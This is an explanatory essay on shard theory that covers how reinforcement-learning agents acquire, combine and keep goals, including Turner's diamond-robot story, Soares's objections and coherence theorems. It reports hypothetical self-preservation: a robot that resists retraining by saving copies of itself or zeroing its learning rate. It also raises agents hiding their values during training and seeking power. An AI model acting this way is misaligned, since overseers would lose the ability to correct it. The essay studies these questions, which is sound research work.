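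Next, the planner begins to model the heuristics. It simulates situations, predicts how the heuristics would respond, and infers what they tend to bring about. The person in the forest might conclude that the point of becoming alert is to avoid an ambush. Once that goal is explicit, they can watch for movement in the grass, which never triggered the reflex, and avoid camping beside a noisy waterfall. Ruthenis expects planning to spread because an explicit goal can guide the agent where the original reflex would never activate.

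The resulting goals are proxies, because the planner infers them from heuristics that were only correlated with reward. Ruthenis thinks the agent will then combine goals where it can, leaving those with nothing in common separate. His example is a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, the man decides that what he values is status, and he would then happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

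The outcome can depend on the order of events. Someone in a country with few spiders may enjoy pictures of spiders and facts about them, and conclude that they like spiders. If they then move somewhere full of spiders and find that they are frightened, they might decide they like spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear. If they had been afraid from the start, they might never have come to like spiders much.

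Halfway through this development, the agent is close to a bounded optimiser with many proxy goals. It has one planner and a collection of heuristics that influence the planner and supply its goals. Ruthenis regards this as a stage on the way to something more unified.

### Turner's objections

Turner liked much of the essay, including its idea of a shared channel through which heuristics signal how strongly they apply. But he distrusted how much it relied on arguments about what selection would favour.

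Turner has explained this distrust with a story about a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows no biology. The gunsmith predicts that wolves will evolve sniper rifles, because a wolf with a rifle would have an enormous advantage over other wolves. He is right about the advantage, but no sequence of mutations leads to sniper rifles. Turner makes the same point about AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft. If a glitch gave it a million points for a precise series of 300 actions, exploiting the glitch would score far better than anything else. But the program would almost certainly never stumble on that series, and training can only reinforce what the program has tried.

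Ruthenis replied that he had tried to reason about small local steps, not only about which design would score best in the end. That is a fair defence of his case against wiring the planner to reward, the first half of his argument, which holds that no series of useful steps leads to that design, but it is a weaker defence of his claim that planning will take over. In the toy example, planning never spreads to familiar situations, because the reflexes already score 1.0 there and every use of the planner reduces reward. For it to spread, the planner would have to outperform the reflexes in familiar situations, or the agent would have to encounter new situations more often.

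Turner also disagreed about where the planner comes from. He thinks it probably grows out of the heuristics. Five rules might each depend on whether the agent can reach the other side of the room, and a network with a bias toward simplicity would tend to compute this once and share the result. This shared machinery could gradually become a planner. If so, training never has to connect the planner to the heuristics, because they were using it from the beginning, and Turner saw no reason for them to lose control of it later. Ruthenis was open to this origin but thought the outcome would be the same wherever the planner came from.

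Turner's version would remove the toy example's largest assumption. It would also mean that the agent came to plan gradually, as more and more rules relied on the same predictions. But relying on shared predictions is still not the same as comparing several courses of action, and neither of them had an experiment showing a network progress from one to the other.

### Whether people learn to plan from each other

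Both accounts assume that planning develops out of simpler responses within the individual. A critic argued in 2023 that this picture is wrong even for humans. In the critic's view, people have no general planner, and human planning is a collection of separate behaviours they pick up from others.

The critic's main example came from Steven Byrnes, who had described the brain planning to order a cake a week ahead. The critic doubted that Byrnes's brain was searching through a model of the coming week, and thought it more likely that he had learned from other people to order food in advance and that hunger reminded him of the habit. The critic also liked cake but had never thought of ordering food a week ahead. Similarly, a teenager who looks at universities near the end of school may be doing what people that age normally do rather than working backwards from a long-term goal.

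This account has an answer to a difficulty for shard theory. If reward strengthens whatever ran in the last half-minute, it can't easily teach someone to place an order whose benefit comes a week later. People can learn this from their culture, though, because they copy whoever seems successful, and over many generations the habits that survive tend to serve some goal. A company founder, for example, takes on a role that comes with a story about pursuing a goal, along with many smaller habits that help. The critic guessed that an animal as clever as a human but with weaker social rewards would become good at moving around and meeting its needs without developing general planning.

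The evidence for this is mostly introspection, and the critic admitted to knowing little of the relevant fields. The examples also fit a less radical view, in which people learn from each other which plans to consider but still use a general ability to compare and adapt them. For example, someone who has learned the habit of ordering cake still has to notice that they will be away next week.

If the critic is right, the crude planner in the toy example comes from imitation, and reward only decides when to use it. Language models could acquire planning this way, because they learn to imitate human writing, including written plans, before reinforcement learning starts. A network that learns a game from scratch has nobody to imitate, yet one trained on the puzzle game Sokoban still came to form plans. So imitation can't be the only way to acquire planning, even if it is the only way for people.

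### Gradual changes in parameters and sudden changes in behaviour

Even if training has a path of small steps to follow, behaviour need not change gradually along it. The gate in the toy example shows this. Suppose one adjustable number sets its probability of choosing planning in new situations, as in the policies with two actions. That number changes slowly while the probability is close to 0 and fastest when it is near one half. If training follows the average gradient, the probability takes about three and a half times as long to go from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 90%. The agent would hardly ever plan for a long period, and then its behaviour would change fairly quickly. If the agent always took the gate's more probable option, it would switch from reflexes to planning in a single step.

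A strict test can make an improvement look more sudden than it is. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 60%. Partly for this reason, some researchers have argued that sudden jumps in ability are an illusion created by all-or-nothing scoring. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes changes in behaviour from changes in a network's internal mechanisms, and notes that the two need not happen together or be equally abrupt. An ability can therefore appear suddenly even if its mechanism developed slowly.

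The most direct evidence from reinforcement learning comes from Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They used REINFORCE to train a network to move a mouse around an open 11-by-11 grid, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese quickly. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere.

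When training mixed the two kinds of episode, the policy typically went through three stages. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it took a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese where possible. Finally it went straight to the cheese. The policy stayed almost unchanged for long periods and then switched quickly, and under some settings it skipped the middle stage. If training had stopped in the middle stage, it would have produced an agent that heads for the corner, which is goal misgeneralisation.

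Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between reward and complexity. They measure complexity by a quantity called the *local learning coefficient*, which is low when a large region of nearby parameter settings performs almost equally well. In 25 runs with one choice of settings it averaged about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. For an idealised learner, they show that a simple policy gives way to a better but more complex one after roughly n episodes, where

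n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average reward)

If the complexities differ by 100 and the average rewards by 0.1, the switch comes after about 9,100 episodes. If the rewards differ by only 0.01, it takes about 117,000. A simple proxy can therefore last a long time if pursuing the real target earns only slightly more. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that how closely ordinary training follows this idealised learner is still an open question.

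They contrast their results with the common assumption that later policies refine and add to earlier ones. Their theory allows the underlying algorithm to change completely between stages. That would be a problem for Ruthenis's argument, which depends on training keeping the heuristics that work. But the mouse experiment doesn't show planning replacing reflexes. In an open grid, rules like "if the cheese is to the left, go left" are enough to reach it, so all three policies could be sets of rules. The experiment does show that an agent's apparent goal can change abruptly under a policy gradient method.

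Whether progress is smooth may depend on the training problems. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed how a very small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learned to carry out chains of operations. The network earned a reward only if its final answer was right. When training included chains of many lengths, each only moderately longer than the last, success on one length helped the network learn the next, and progress was steady. When the gaps between lengths were large, the network got almost no reward on the next length for a long time, then mastered it quickly.

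During those plateaus, training on the shorter chains kept sharpening the network's internal features long after it had mastered those chains, and this eventually made the longer chains learnable. When the network trained only on long chains, the training signal was vanishingly small at the start. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained language models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

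This suggests that crossing shard theory's gap depends on how the environment's problems increase in difficulty. If they need one step of foresight, then two, then three, training can reward each small improvement in planning. If they jump from problems reflexes can solve to problems that need a long plan, planning may not develop at all, or may develop suddenly. But Huang and colleagues assumed, much as the toy example does, that the network could already perform each single operation and only had to learn how to put operations in order.

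Engineers can sometimes supply the missing steps. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes language models that never solved certain programming problems in any sampled attempt, so rewarding only complete solutions taught them nothing. The researchers first rewarded the fraction of tests that each program passed. After this warm-up, the models still solved fewer than 1% of the problems completely. When the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions, a model would suddenly find the key strategy, and its success rate would rise to nearly 100%. Testing the model just after the warm-up would have given little sign of this rise.

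The timing of such jumps also depends partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that language models that differ only in their starting parameters acquire an ability at randomly varying points in training. Two agents with the same rewards could therefore finish training with one still relying on reflexes in situations where the other plans.

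### Whether the type of network matters

Shard theorists have sometimes claimed that an agent's values depend relatively little on its architecture, the way its network is put together. On this view, a large enough transformer and a large enough convolutional network, the type often used for images, should end up with similar values if they receive the same training data in the same order. If this were true, findings about goals in a small maze network would be more likely to hold for a language model.

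Chan called the claim very controversial and said he was confused about it himself. Different architectures often have similar abilities at similar sizes, which is some evidence for it. But his own work on small networks had shown that their internal mechanisms can be very different. His example was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 gives 2. Networks can learn to do this by representing numbers as waves of several frequencies. A one-layer transformer used between 3 and 5 key frequencies. A two-layer perceptron, a simpler type of network, used up to 50, despite having a comparable number of parameters.

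The random starting point caused variation as well as the architecture. Chan trained four more one-layer transformers on the same data, changing only the starting point. Three learned 4 key frequencies and one learned 3, and the frequencies themselves also differed.

This is good evidence that architecture affects how a network computes something, but these networks had no goals and didn't learn from reward. Two agents could use different mechanisms and still pursue the same things. But Chan also expected many future architectures to differ in how engineers combine large transformers, and thought these differences might affect how values form more than existing ones do.

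The claim is more doubtful for planning. The rewards and the data may largely determine what an agent comes to pursue, but searching several moves ahead takes computation. A network that can do only a few steps of calculation before each action cannot search far ahead, however much reward doing so would bring. The same training could therefore produce a planner in one network and only more reflexes in another.

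## A robot trained to want diamonds: whether the many goals last

An agent that learns many goals in training may not keep them. Further training can strengthen some and not others, and an agent clever enough to understand itself might rearrange them. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) tells a story about one such case, in which a robot comes to care about diamonds while it is still unintelligent and still cares about them after humans can no longer control it.

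Turner chose diamonds to avoid having to say what people value. The plan succeeds if the robot makes a great many diamonds, even if it doesn't maximise them and even if it kills everyone. He thinks it would be extremely hard to produce an agent that pursues only a single quantity like that, so his robot has other goals too. He admits that he made up many of the details, and he considers language modelling a likelier route to highly capable AI.

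### How the robot comes to want diamonds

Before it receives any reward, the network learns to predict a large body of images, text and other data, and then to imitate people moving around in simulations. Both datasets contain more diamonds than usual, and some of the people walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects the network to have a concept of diamond by the end of this stage.

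The trainers then begin reinforcement learning, using a policy gradient method and rewarding the robot for approaching a diamond. Because the network already has a concept of diamonds, a small change is enough to produce the rule "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it". The same updates could also produce rules about gems or shiny objects. To prevent this, the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, a shiny white object or five chairs, and penalise the robot for approaching. Turner imagines 50 to 1,000 such trials. At this point the robot doesn't know that it is in training, so it can't hide a liking for shiny things by behaving well.

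The tasks then get harder, from simulated chess to real-world mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. Turner expects the diamond shard to dominate mainly because every reward strengthens it, while solving a maze strengthens maze-solving rules and winning at chess strengthens chess rules. He also expects the robot to keep its original concept of diamond as it learns more advanced ones, because decisions based on the original concept already earn the reward, and using a stranger one would earn little extra reward.

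The trainers also offer the robot gambles. They penalise it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so this training pushes the robot towards comparing expected numbers of diamonds.

Turner thinks the robot will learn to plan through imitation, or soon after the diamond shard forms. He pictures a shared planner that starts with a rough plan, predicts its results and lets shards modify it. The diamond shard can then favour plans that training never rewarded, such as taking over server farms. Other shards form too. Because gaining power helps with many tasks, the robot comes to seek power for its own sake as well as to get diamonds.

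### How the robot protects its goals

Eventually the robot has to model its own decisions, because it can't predict what it will see next without predicting what it will do. Turner compares this to a person who wants pretzels only when near a bag of them. If they forget this, they will wrongly predict that they can walk past the bag and leave the house without eating any.

The same self-knowledge lets the robot predict how further training will change it. If it is mainly motivated by diamonds, it will reject a plan that would make it care less about them, because that plan leads to fewer diamonds. It can also save copies of itself to return to, test changes on a copy, or set its own learning rate to zero before a bad update. These methods require access to its own parameters, and humans have no such access to their own brains.

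By the time the robot's values settle, Turner imagines the following shards.

| Shard | Where it is most active |
|---|---|
| Acquiring diamonds | Most situations |
| Being near diamonds | Where the robot can easily bring diamonds close |
| Seeing diamonds | Where diamonds are nearby |
| Producing diamonds | Where materials and technology are at hand |
| Seeking power | Most situations, especially where it can gain options or improve its chances of survival |
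| Reward | Where reward was easy to get in the past |
| Games | Near a video game, or during one |
| Human approval (weak) | Near people, in surroundings like those of early training |

These shards can conflict. Suppose the robot goes to look at some nearby diamonds and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Acquiring the 100 first and looking at the nearby ones afterwards would have satisfied both shards. Turner expects the robot to rewrite itself to remove such conflicts, until its shards become parts of one stable utility function that applies everywhere. He calls this a *values handshake*. In his story, many of the goals last but stop depending on context.

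Turner lists several things that could go wrong. For example, the robot might at first believe it is a single body and then discover that it runs on a server farm. It is unclear what a goal of being near diamonds would mean after that.

### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, raised four objections in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He began by doubting that this training would produce intelligence. He argued that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them, while adding tasks that require thought would also reward goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

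Turner replied that his tasks do require thought, and that reinforcement could make the robot better than the people it had imitated. Simple statistical formulas often beat human experts, who tend to choose the right factors but weigh them badly. Similarly, reinforcement might improve how the robot combines skills it already has.

That is a reasonable answer about intelligence, but it does little to address the extra goals, which Turner agrees will form. He expects the diamond shard to dominate because every reward involves a diamond. But in a varied set of tasks, understanding the world would also contribute to nearly every reward, so his argument seems to support a dominant curiosity shard just as well.

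Soares also expected the robot to learn goals that resemble wanting diamonds but differ from it, such as a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain style, or for being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these would replace a diamond shard rather than exist alongside it. But he agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, and called this one of the main ways his story could fail.

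Another critic thought the trainers' mistakes would make this problem worse. If the trainers repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, a shard that fits the mistakes will predict reward better than one that responds only to real diamonds. The critic suggested that a shard's weight might grow exponentially with how much it predicts correctly. For example, if the mistaken shard's relative weight doubled each time it predicted a reward that the diamond shard missed, ten systematic mistakes in a thousand trials would give it about a thousand times the diamond shard's weight.

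Turner expected a few mistakes to weaken the diamond shard only slightly. The critic later said that exponential growth was not obvious and that the objection did not depend on it. Pope expected both kinds of shard to form, which might make the robot prefer cut and polished diamonds to rough slabs.

Soares's objection about reflection bears most directly on whether goals last. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand people one after another, he said, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or to care less about the people in front of them. The weaker feeling can prevail in such conflicts. A person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it might stop. Soares saw no reason why a robot that resolved many such conflicts would end up wanting diamonds.

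Turner replied that a robot that makes decisions mainly based on diamonds would not adopt a utility function that leads to no diamonds. He thought a shard was most at risk when it directly opposed other powerful shards, as a shard for mocking people opposes one for being kind to them. Shards for making diamonds and making staples would compete only for materials, and the robot could use a different kind of comet for each. Turner still considered the objection a real worry.

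One commenter on Soares's essay suggests treating reflection as a context like any other, and rewarding the robot for reaching pro-diamond conclusions while it reflects. Another predicts that the goals most closely tied to planning, such as seeking power or doing science, will survive. This commenter wants ice cream whenever they see it but doesn't think eating it is morally valuable, and expects reflective agents to treat most shards the same way, as urges to plan around.

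Commenters also argue about the human case. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants and gave them proxies such as wanting sex and safety for their children. One commenter pointed out that people have not stopped having children as they became more powerful. Another replied that birth rates tend to fall as education and income rise, because contraception separates sex from reproduction and some people keep pets instead of having babies. If each generation is smaller than the last, there will eventually be no descendants.

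Soares's final complaint was that Turner had solved the wrong problem. MIRI had posed the diamond problem as a test of whether anyone could build an AI that definitely optimises one simple thing, because knowing how would teach researchers how to aim intelligent systems in general. Turner replied that he hadn't claimed to solve that problem and thought MIRI should have chosen a different one. He compared his proposal to advising people to use deep learning for computer vision, which was useful advice even though it didn't explain how the resulting networks would work.

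### Whether planning shards displace reactive ones

Turner's handshake lets even minor shards keep some influence, but some might lose most of theirs before it happens. In his summary of shard theory, Chan describes how a shard that plans in all contexts could displace shards that merely react. Reward strengthens only computations that ran, so the planning shard can keep the others from being reinforced by steering the agent away from situations that activate them. For example, someone's concern for their health might keep them out of a sweet shop. Their craving for sweets then isn't activated or reinforced, while each healthy choice strengthens the concern for health.

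Chan illustrates this with a toy model in which each shard produces one number, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities of following each shard. With two shards, the weaker one's share of decisions is

weaker shard's share = 1 / (1 + e^d)

where d is the difference between the logits. If the logits are equal, each shard governs half the decisions. Now suppose that only the planning shard is reinforced. The reactive shard's share falls to 27% when the planning shard's logit is 1 higher, 12% when it is 2 higher, and about 5% when it is 3 higher. The reactive shard's own logit hasn't changed. Chan adds that training methods that favour simpler networks might eventually remove it.

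This model leaves out context, which matters a lot in shard theory. Suppose the planning shard's logit is 4, and the craving's is 1 on the street but 5 inside the shop. The craving then determines about 5% of decisions on the street and 73% in the shop, so the planning shard stays in control only if it keeps the person out of the shop. Turner gives the similar example of a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes violent. He can avoid the house if he knows this about himself, but he would still be dangerous if he had to go back.

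The diamond robot can't always avoid such situations in training, because its trainers choose its tasks. They could keep giving it video games, for example, which would keep strengthening its games shard. Displacement should be strongest when an agent's own choices largely determine what it experiences.

Chan was unsure whether agents would become more coherent through this kind of power struggle or through their shards merging. If the diamond shard displaced the games shard, the robot would almost never play games, but if the two merged or bargained, it would probably still set aside some time for games.

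Bargaining requires predictions about what each agreement would bring, and a shard as simple as a thermostat can't make any. The planner would have to represent that shard's interests, much as Ruthenis's planner works out what its heuristics tend to achieve. Turner's handshake includes only the shards that are active when it happens, so a dormant shard might be left out. An agent has a separate reason to reconcile its goals, because others may be able to exploit the conflicts between them.

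### Whether training can shape the final values

If timing affects which shards survive, an agent's final values may depend on the order of its experiences, which is called *path dependence*. Chan gives the example of a simple learner that estimates the value of each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it can take a route worth 1 or a route worth 10, and both estimates start at 0. If it tries the route worth 1 first, that estimate rises above 0 and it never tries the other route.

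Turner defines *value drift* as a substantial change, caused by reinforcement, in the relative influence of the shards active in everyday situations. In one of his examples, Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. She wants to please him, but as an atheist she would reject a plan to convert for his sake. She is less opposed to going to church because it might be interesting. She goes, finds it rewarding, and gradually develops a religious shard that leads her to convert.

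One reader objected that, if Alice's shards share a world model, her atheism shard should also have access to the prediction that she will convert. Turner suggested that some planning is unconscious, so its predictions may not reach every shard, but he called this an important uncertainty.

Existing values can also prevent drift. In *peligrietzer s shortform*, peligrietzer describes trying ketamine before studying mathematics. The experience directly reinforced doing so again, but it also taught him that the habit conflicted with one of his strong existing values, and he ended up disposed against it. He concludes that an agent can explore fairly freely without elaborate reasoning to protect its values, although this is one person's account of his own mind.

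Shard theorists also claim that the effects of training are predictable enough to use. They hope to learn which training histories produce which values, then work backwards to a schedule of rewards that produces the values they want. Chan agrees that a suitable schedule exists in principle but thinks it would be hard to find. Even his small networks for modular addition turned out differently depending on their starting parameters.

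Pope has pointed to evidence of more regularity. Researchers who compared image classifiers found that networks learned to classify the examples in a similar order, even when their architectures differed. But they also constructed artificial datasets where this pattern disappeared. Neither result is about goals, so neither settles whether rewards can reliably shape an agent's values.

Chan also doubts that history matters as much as shard theorists think, because an agent trained on many tasks should tend to lose any value that reduces its reward, unless it deliberately hides that value during training. Turner distrusts such arguments for the same reason he distrusted the gunsmith's prediction about wolves.

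A commenter on Soares's essay proposed training a million agents with slightly different rewards, studying how much each one cares about diamonds, and using the results to design the next batch. Researchers could repeat this with bananas and chairs. But the agents that appeared to care most about diamonds might just be better liars, so the commenter thought the plan would depend on reliable ways to examine the agents' internal workings.

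### Whether many weak goals are safer than one

Having many goals might make an agent safer if each goal limits the others. Turner thinks this helps explain why human values are fairly robust. People are guided by thousands of small influences, and losing one doesn't usually ruin the rest. But the critic who worried about trainers' mistakes had already objected to Pope that proxies tend to fail together, because a situation that makes one fail will often do the same to others like it.

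Suppose nine equally weighted shards vote on each plan, and each misjudges 10% of plans. The majority will misjudge roughly one plan in 1,100 if the shards' errors are independent, but one in ten if they all make the same errors, which is no better than a single shard. Shards that learned from the same rewards are likely to share at least some errors.

*Value drift threat models* argues that an agent with a thousand goals, or shards, would not be safe even if one of them happened to be perfectly aligned with humans. Training selected the whole set of shards for doing well on some measure, so the aligned shard has to work with the others in a way that once optimised that measure.

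Much of the concern about misaligned AI is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers whether this applies to an agent driven by many competing heuristics, each active only in certain contexts. Such an agent might not pursue power indefinitely, because its goals would limit each other.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think there is still a danger that the AI would seek power. Reinforcement learning can produce a network that plans internally, and a highly capable AI would probably plan because planning is useful. It could then work out for itself that power would help it achieve its goals. Even if it couldn't plan, training would have selected useful heuristics, which might include dangerous ways of gaining power. They suggest that many people would similarly take control of humanity if they could do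 so securely, perhaps because those people had learned that power over others helps them get what they want.

They also cite a mathematical result that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. This is weaker evidence about an agent that only follows heuristics, since it need not behave optimally and may never have practised seeking power on a large scale. They accept that agents without coherent goals may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking, but say that nobody has yet confirmed this in complex environments.

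Turner's robot does learn to seek power for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a mathematical example to show how much damage can result from treating a means as an end. The example has three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* gives −1, and the *terminal goal* gives a large reward, M. An agent that tries to leave the common state has a small probability, ε, of reaching the instrumental goal at each step. There it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, from which it always returns to the common state. For the diamond robot, the instrumental goal might be building a mine, which takes effort and is worth doing only for the diamonds that follow.

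Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1 in 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two. The agent earns 20 − 1 = 19 per cycle, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best it can do. If it stays at the instrumental goal, it gets −1 per step, which is the worst it can do.

Suppose the designers mistakenly give the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under this reward, an agent that stays there earns 1 per step, while one that completes the cycle earns only 21 / 102, or about 0.21. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore stay at the instrumental goal and get the worst possible result by the true standard. With these numbers, any reward above about 0.2 for the instrumental goal has this effect.

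Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as mixing up reward with *value*, which also takes into account the rewards that are likely to follow from a state. Apart from changes of scale and constant shifts, the mistaken reward function is

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β measures how far the designers have confused the two. With M at 20 and ε at 1 in 100, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 6%. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very small β has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

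Designers could make this mistake by learning a reward function from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of reward learning assumes that choices depend only on the rewards within the options shown, but people also consider what will happen afterwards. Marklund and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this method learns value instead of reward.

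Their proof that slight confusion is enough covers only the three-state example. They expect similar problems wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and a valuable but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. They also think their exact definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real settings.

The example suggests that a weak goal can still be dangerous if the agent can keep satisfying it. A robot that cared mostly about diamonds and slightly about having mines might spend all its time on mines, because diamonds take so long to get. But the example is about an error in the reward function, and it assumes an agent that finds the best policy for that reward. A robot whose interest in mines faded once it had built one might still dig for diamonds.

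## An agent offered a series of trades: whether conflicting goals must merge into one

Turner expected his diamond robot to rewrite itself because conflicts between its shards left it with fewer diamonds. Many writers on alignment make a more general version of this argument. An agent whose goals conflict, or whose preferences change with its surroundings, will sometimes make a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards. An intelligent agent would notice this and stop, and an agent that never makes such choices will supposedly act as if it had a single utility function. If so, a planner with many proxy goals would eventually become an optimiser with one goal.

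### Two swaps that lead back to the start

The usual illustration is a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time although together they make it worse off. Suppose the baby who learned to want juice is now a small child whose preferences depend on which room she is in. In the kitchen, she values juice at 0.8 and a toy at 0.2, and in the playroom these values are reversed.

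She is in the kitchen with the toy when someone offers to swap it for juice, for a fee of 0.1 on the same scale. In the kitchen she values juice 0.6 more than the toy, so she pays. She carries the juice into the playroom, where someone offers to swap it back for the toy for another 0.1, and she pays again. She now has the toy she started with and is 0.2 poorer. Ten rounds would cost her 2.0, and she would have accepted any fee below 0.6 per swap.

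A child with the same weights in both rooms would pay for at most one of these swaps. If juice were worth 0.8 to her everywhere, she would buy it in the kitchen and keep it in the playroom.

But the first child may not have lost anything, because she had juice where she wanted juice and a toy where she wanted a toy. If she enjoys whatever she is holding in each room, paying for both swaps gives her 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, while keeping the toy throughout gives her 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. People also pay to heat a house in winter and cool it in summer, which doesn't show that their preferences about temperature are inconsistent. The child's preferences are stable if they concern juice in the kitchen and toys in the playroom, rather than juice and toys in general.

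John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) generalises this reply. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If we treat "New York, from DC" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as two different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. We can keep splitting outcomes like this until no preference depends on how the agent got there.

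Without some limit, this method would excuse any behaviour, since an agent that paid to go in circles forever might like going in circles. We need a separate reason to think that the agent cares about the difference in context. If the child enjoys nothing until bedtime, for example, she gained nothing by paying the fees. And if, while still in the kitchen, she would pay to stop herself from swapping the juice back later, then her kitchen and playroom preferences conflict over what she should have in the playroom, and splitting outcomes doesn't resolve that conflict. Shard theory allows for both agents that would pay to prevent the later swap and agents that wouldn't, because a shard that is active only in the kitchen might still influence plans for the playroom.

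### A committee whose members can object

Goals can also conflict when they are all active at once and the agent has no exchange rate between them. Wentworth models such an agent as a committee that makes a trade only if no member objects. Suppose one member cares only about juice and the other only about toys.

| Option | Value to the juice lover | Value to the toy lover |
|---|---|---|
| A: a full pouch of juice | 3 | 0 |
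| A-minus: the same pouch with a sip missing | 2 | 0 |
| B: a toy | 0 | 3 |

The committee prefers A to A-minus, because the juice lover gains and the toy lover doesn't mind. It has no preference between B and either pouch.

This is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will prefer either pot if it gains an eleventh. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give them one. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) uses this example to define a *preferential gap*, where someone prefers neither option and a small improvement to one doesn't make them prefer it. Preferences with such gaps are *incomplete*. No utility function can represent the committee's preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A-minus,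 while A needs a higher utility than A-minus.

Wentworth argued that such a committee need not waste anything, and that if an agent's preferences over a finite set of options contain no cycles, a committee of utility maximisers with vetoes can represent them. His main real-world example was a financial market, which is very hard to exploit but generally has no utility function of its own, because its choices depend on how past trades have distributed wealth among the traders. He guessed that humans also behave more like a committee than a single maximiser. If he was right, an agent could keep several goals separate without losing anything.

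The committee will never swap A for B, because the juice lover objects. But a single agent with the same preferences could treat the lack of a preference as permission to choose either option. It has no preference between A and B, so if it has A and someone offers it B in exchange, it may accept. If someone then offers it A-minus for B, it may accept that too and end up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

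Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent must never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it took B, so it refuses A-minus and keeps the toy. Following the rule does not go against its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A for a later choice between B and C. With foresight, it would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than A. The rule could force the agent to act against a preference only if it forbade B as worse than A and left only C, which the agent likes less than B. But then C would also be worse than A, so the agent would not have given up A.

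The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and it makes the agent's choices depend on that history. After giving up A, the agent refuses to swap B for A-minus, as if it ranked B higher, but an agent that had never been offered A might accept the same swap. Someone who watched only one of these agents could easily conclude, wrongly, that it has a complete ranking.

### What the theorems prove

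Thornley's larger complaint was about the mathematics people cite for the claim that conflicting goals must merge. Writers on AI safety had said for about fifteen years that "coherence theorems" prove an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a *dominated strategy*. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none.

The best-known of these theorems is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

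- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when both gambles otherwise give it Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

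As Thornley points out, this theorem is not about exploitation or loss. The same is true of Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Dutch book arguments do involve a guaranteed loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

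In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended each of the four conditions with a money pump. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so his case for those three also depends on his pump for completeness. That pump is the sequence of trades from A to B to A-minus, which Thornley's rule blocks.

Thornley therefore has a strong case that avoiding losses doesn't require complete preferences. He doesn't show that advanced AI systems will have incomplete ones, and his argument doesn't cover an agent that pays to make a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with.

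Philosophers disagree about whether incomplete preferences are a fault. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) observe that people have them all the time, and that standard theory treats such people as irrational and gives them no advice. They argue for revising the theory.

### Whether the members should make a deal

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credited Nate Soares with convincing him that a committee with gaps in its preferences does lose something, because its members could do better by making a deal. In their example, John and David share a pizza. The last column of this table, which averages their utilities, is not in the original example.

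| Topping | John | David | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 2 |
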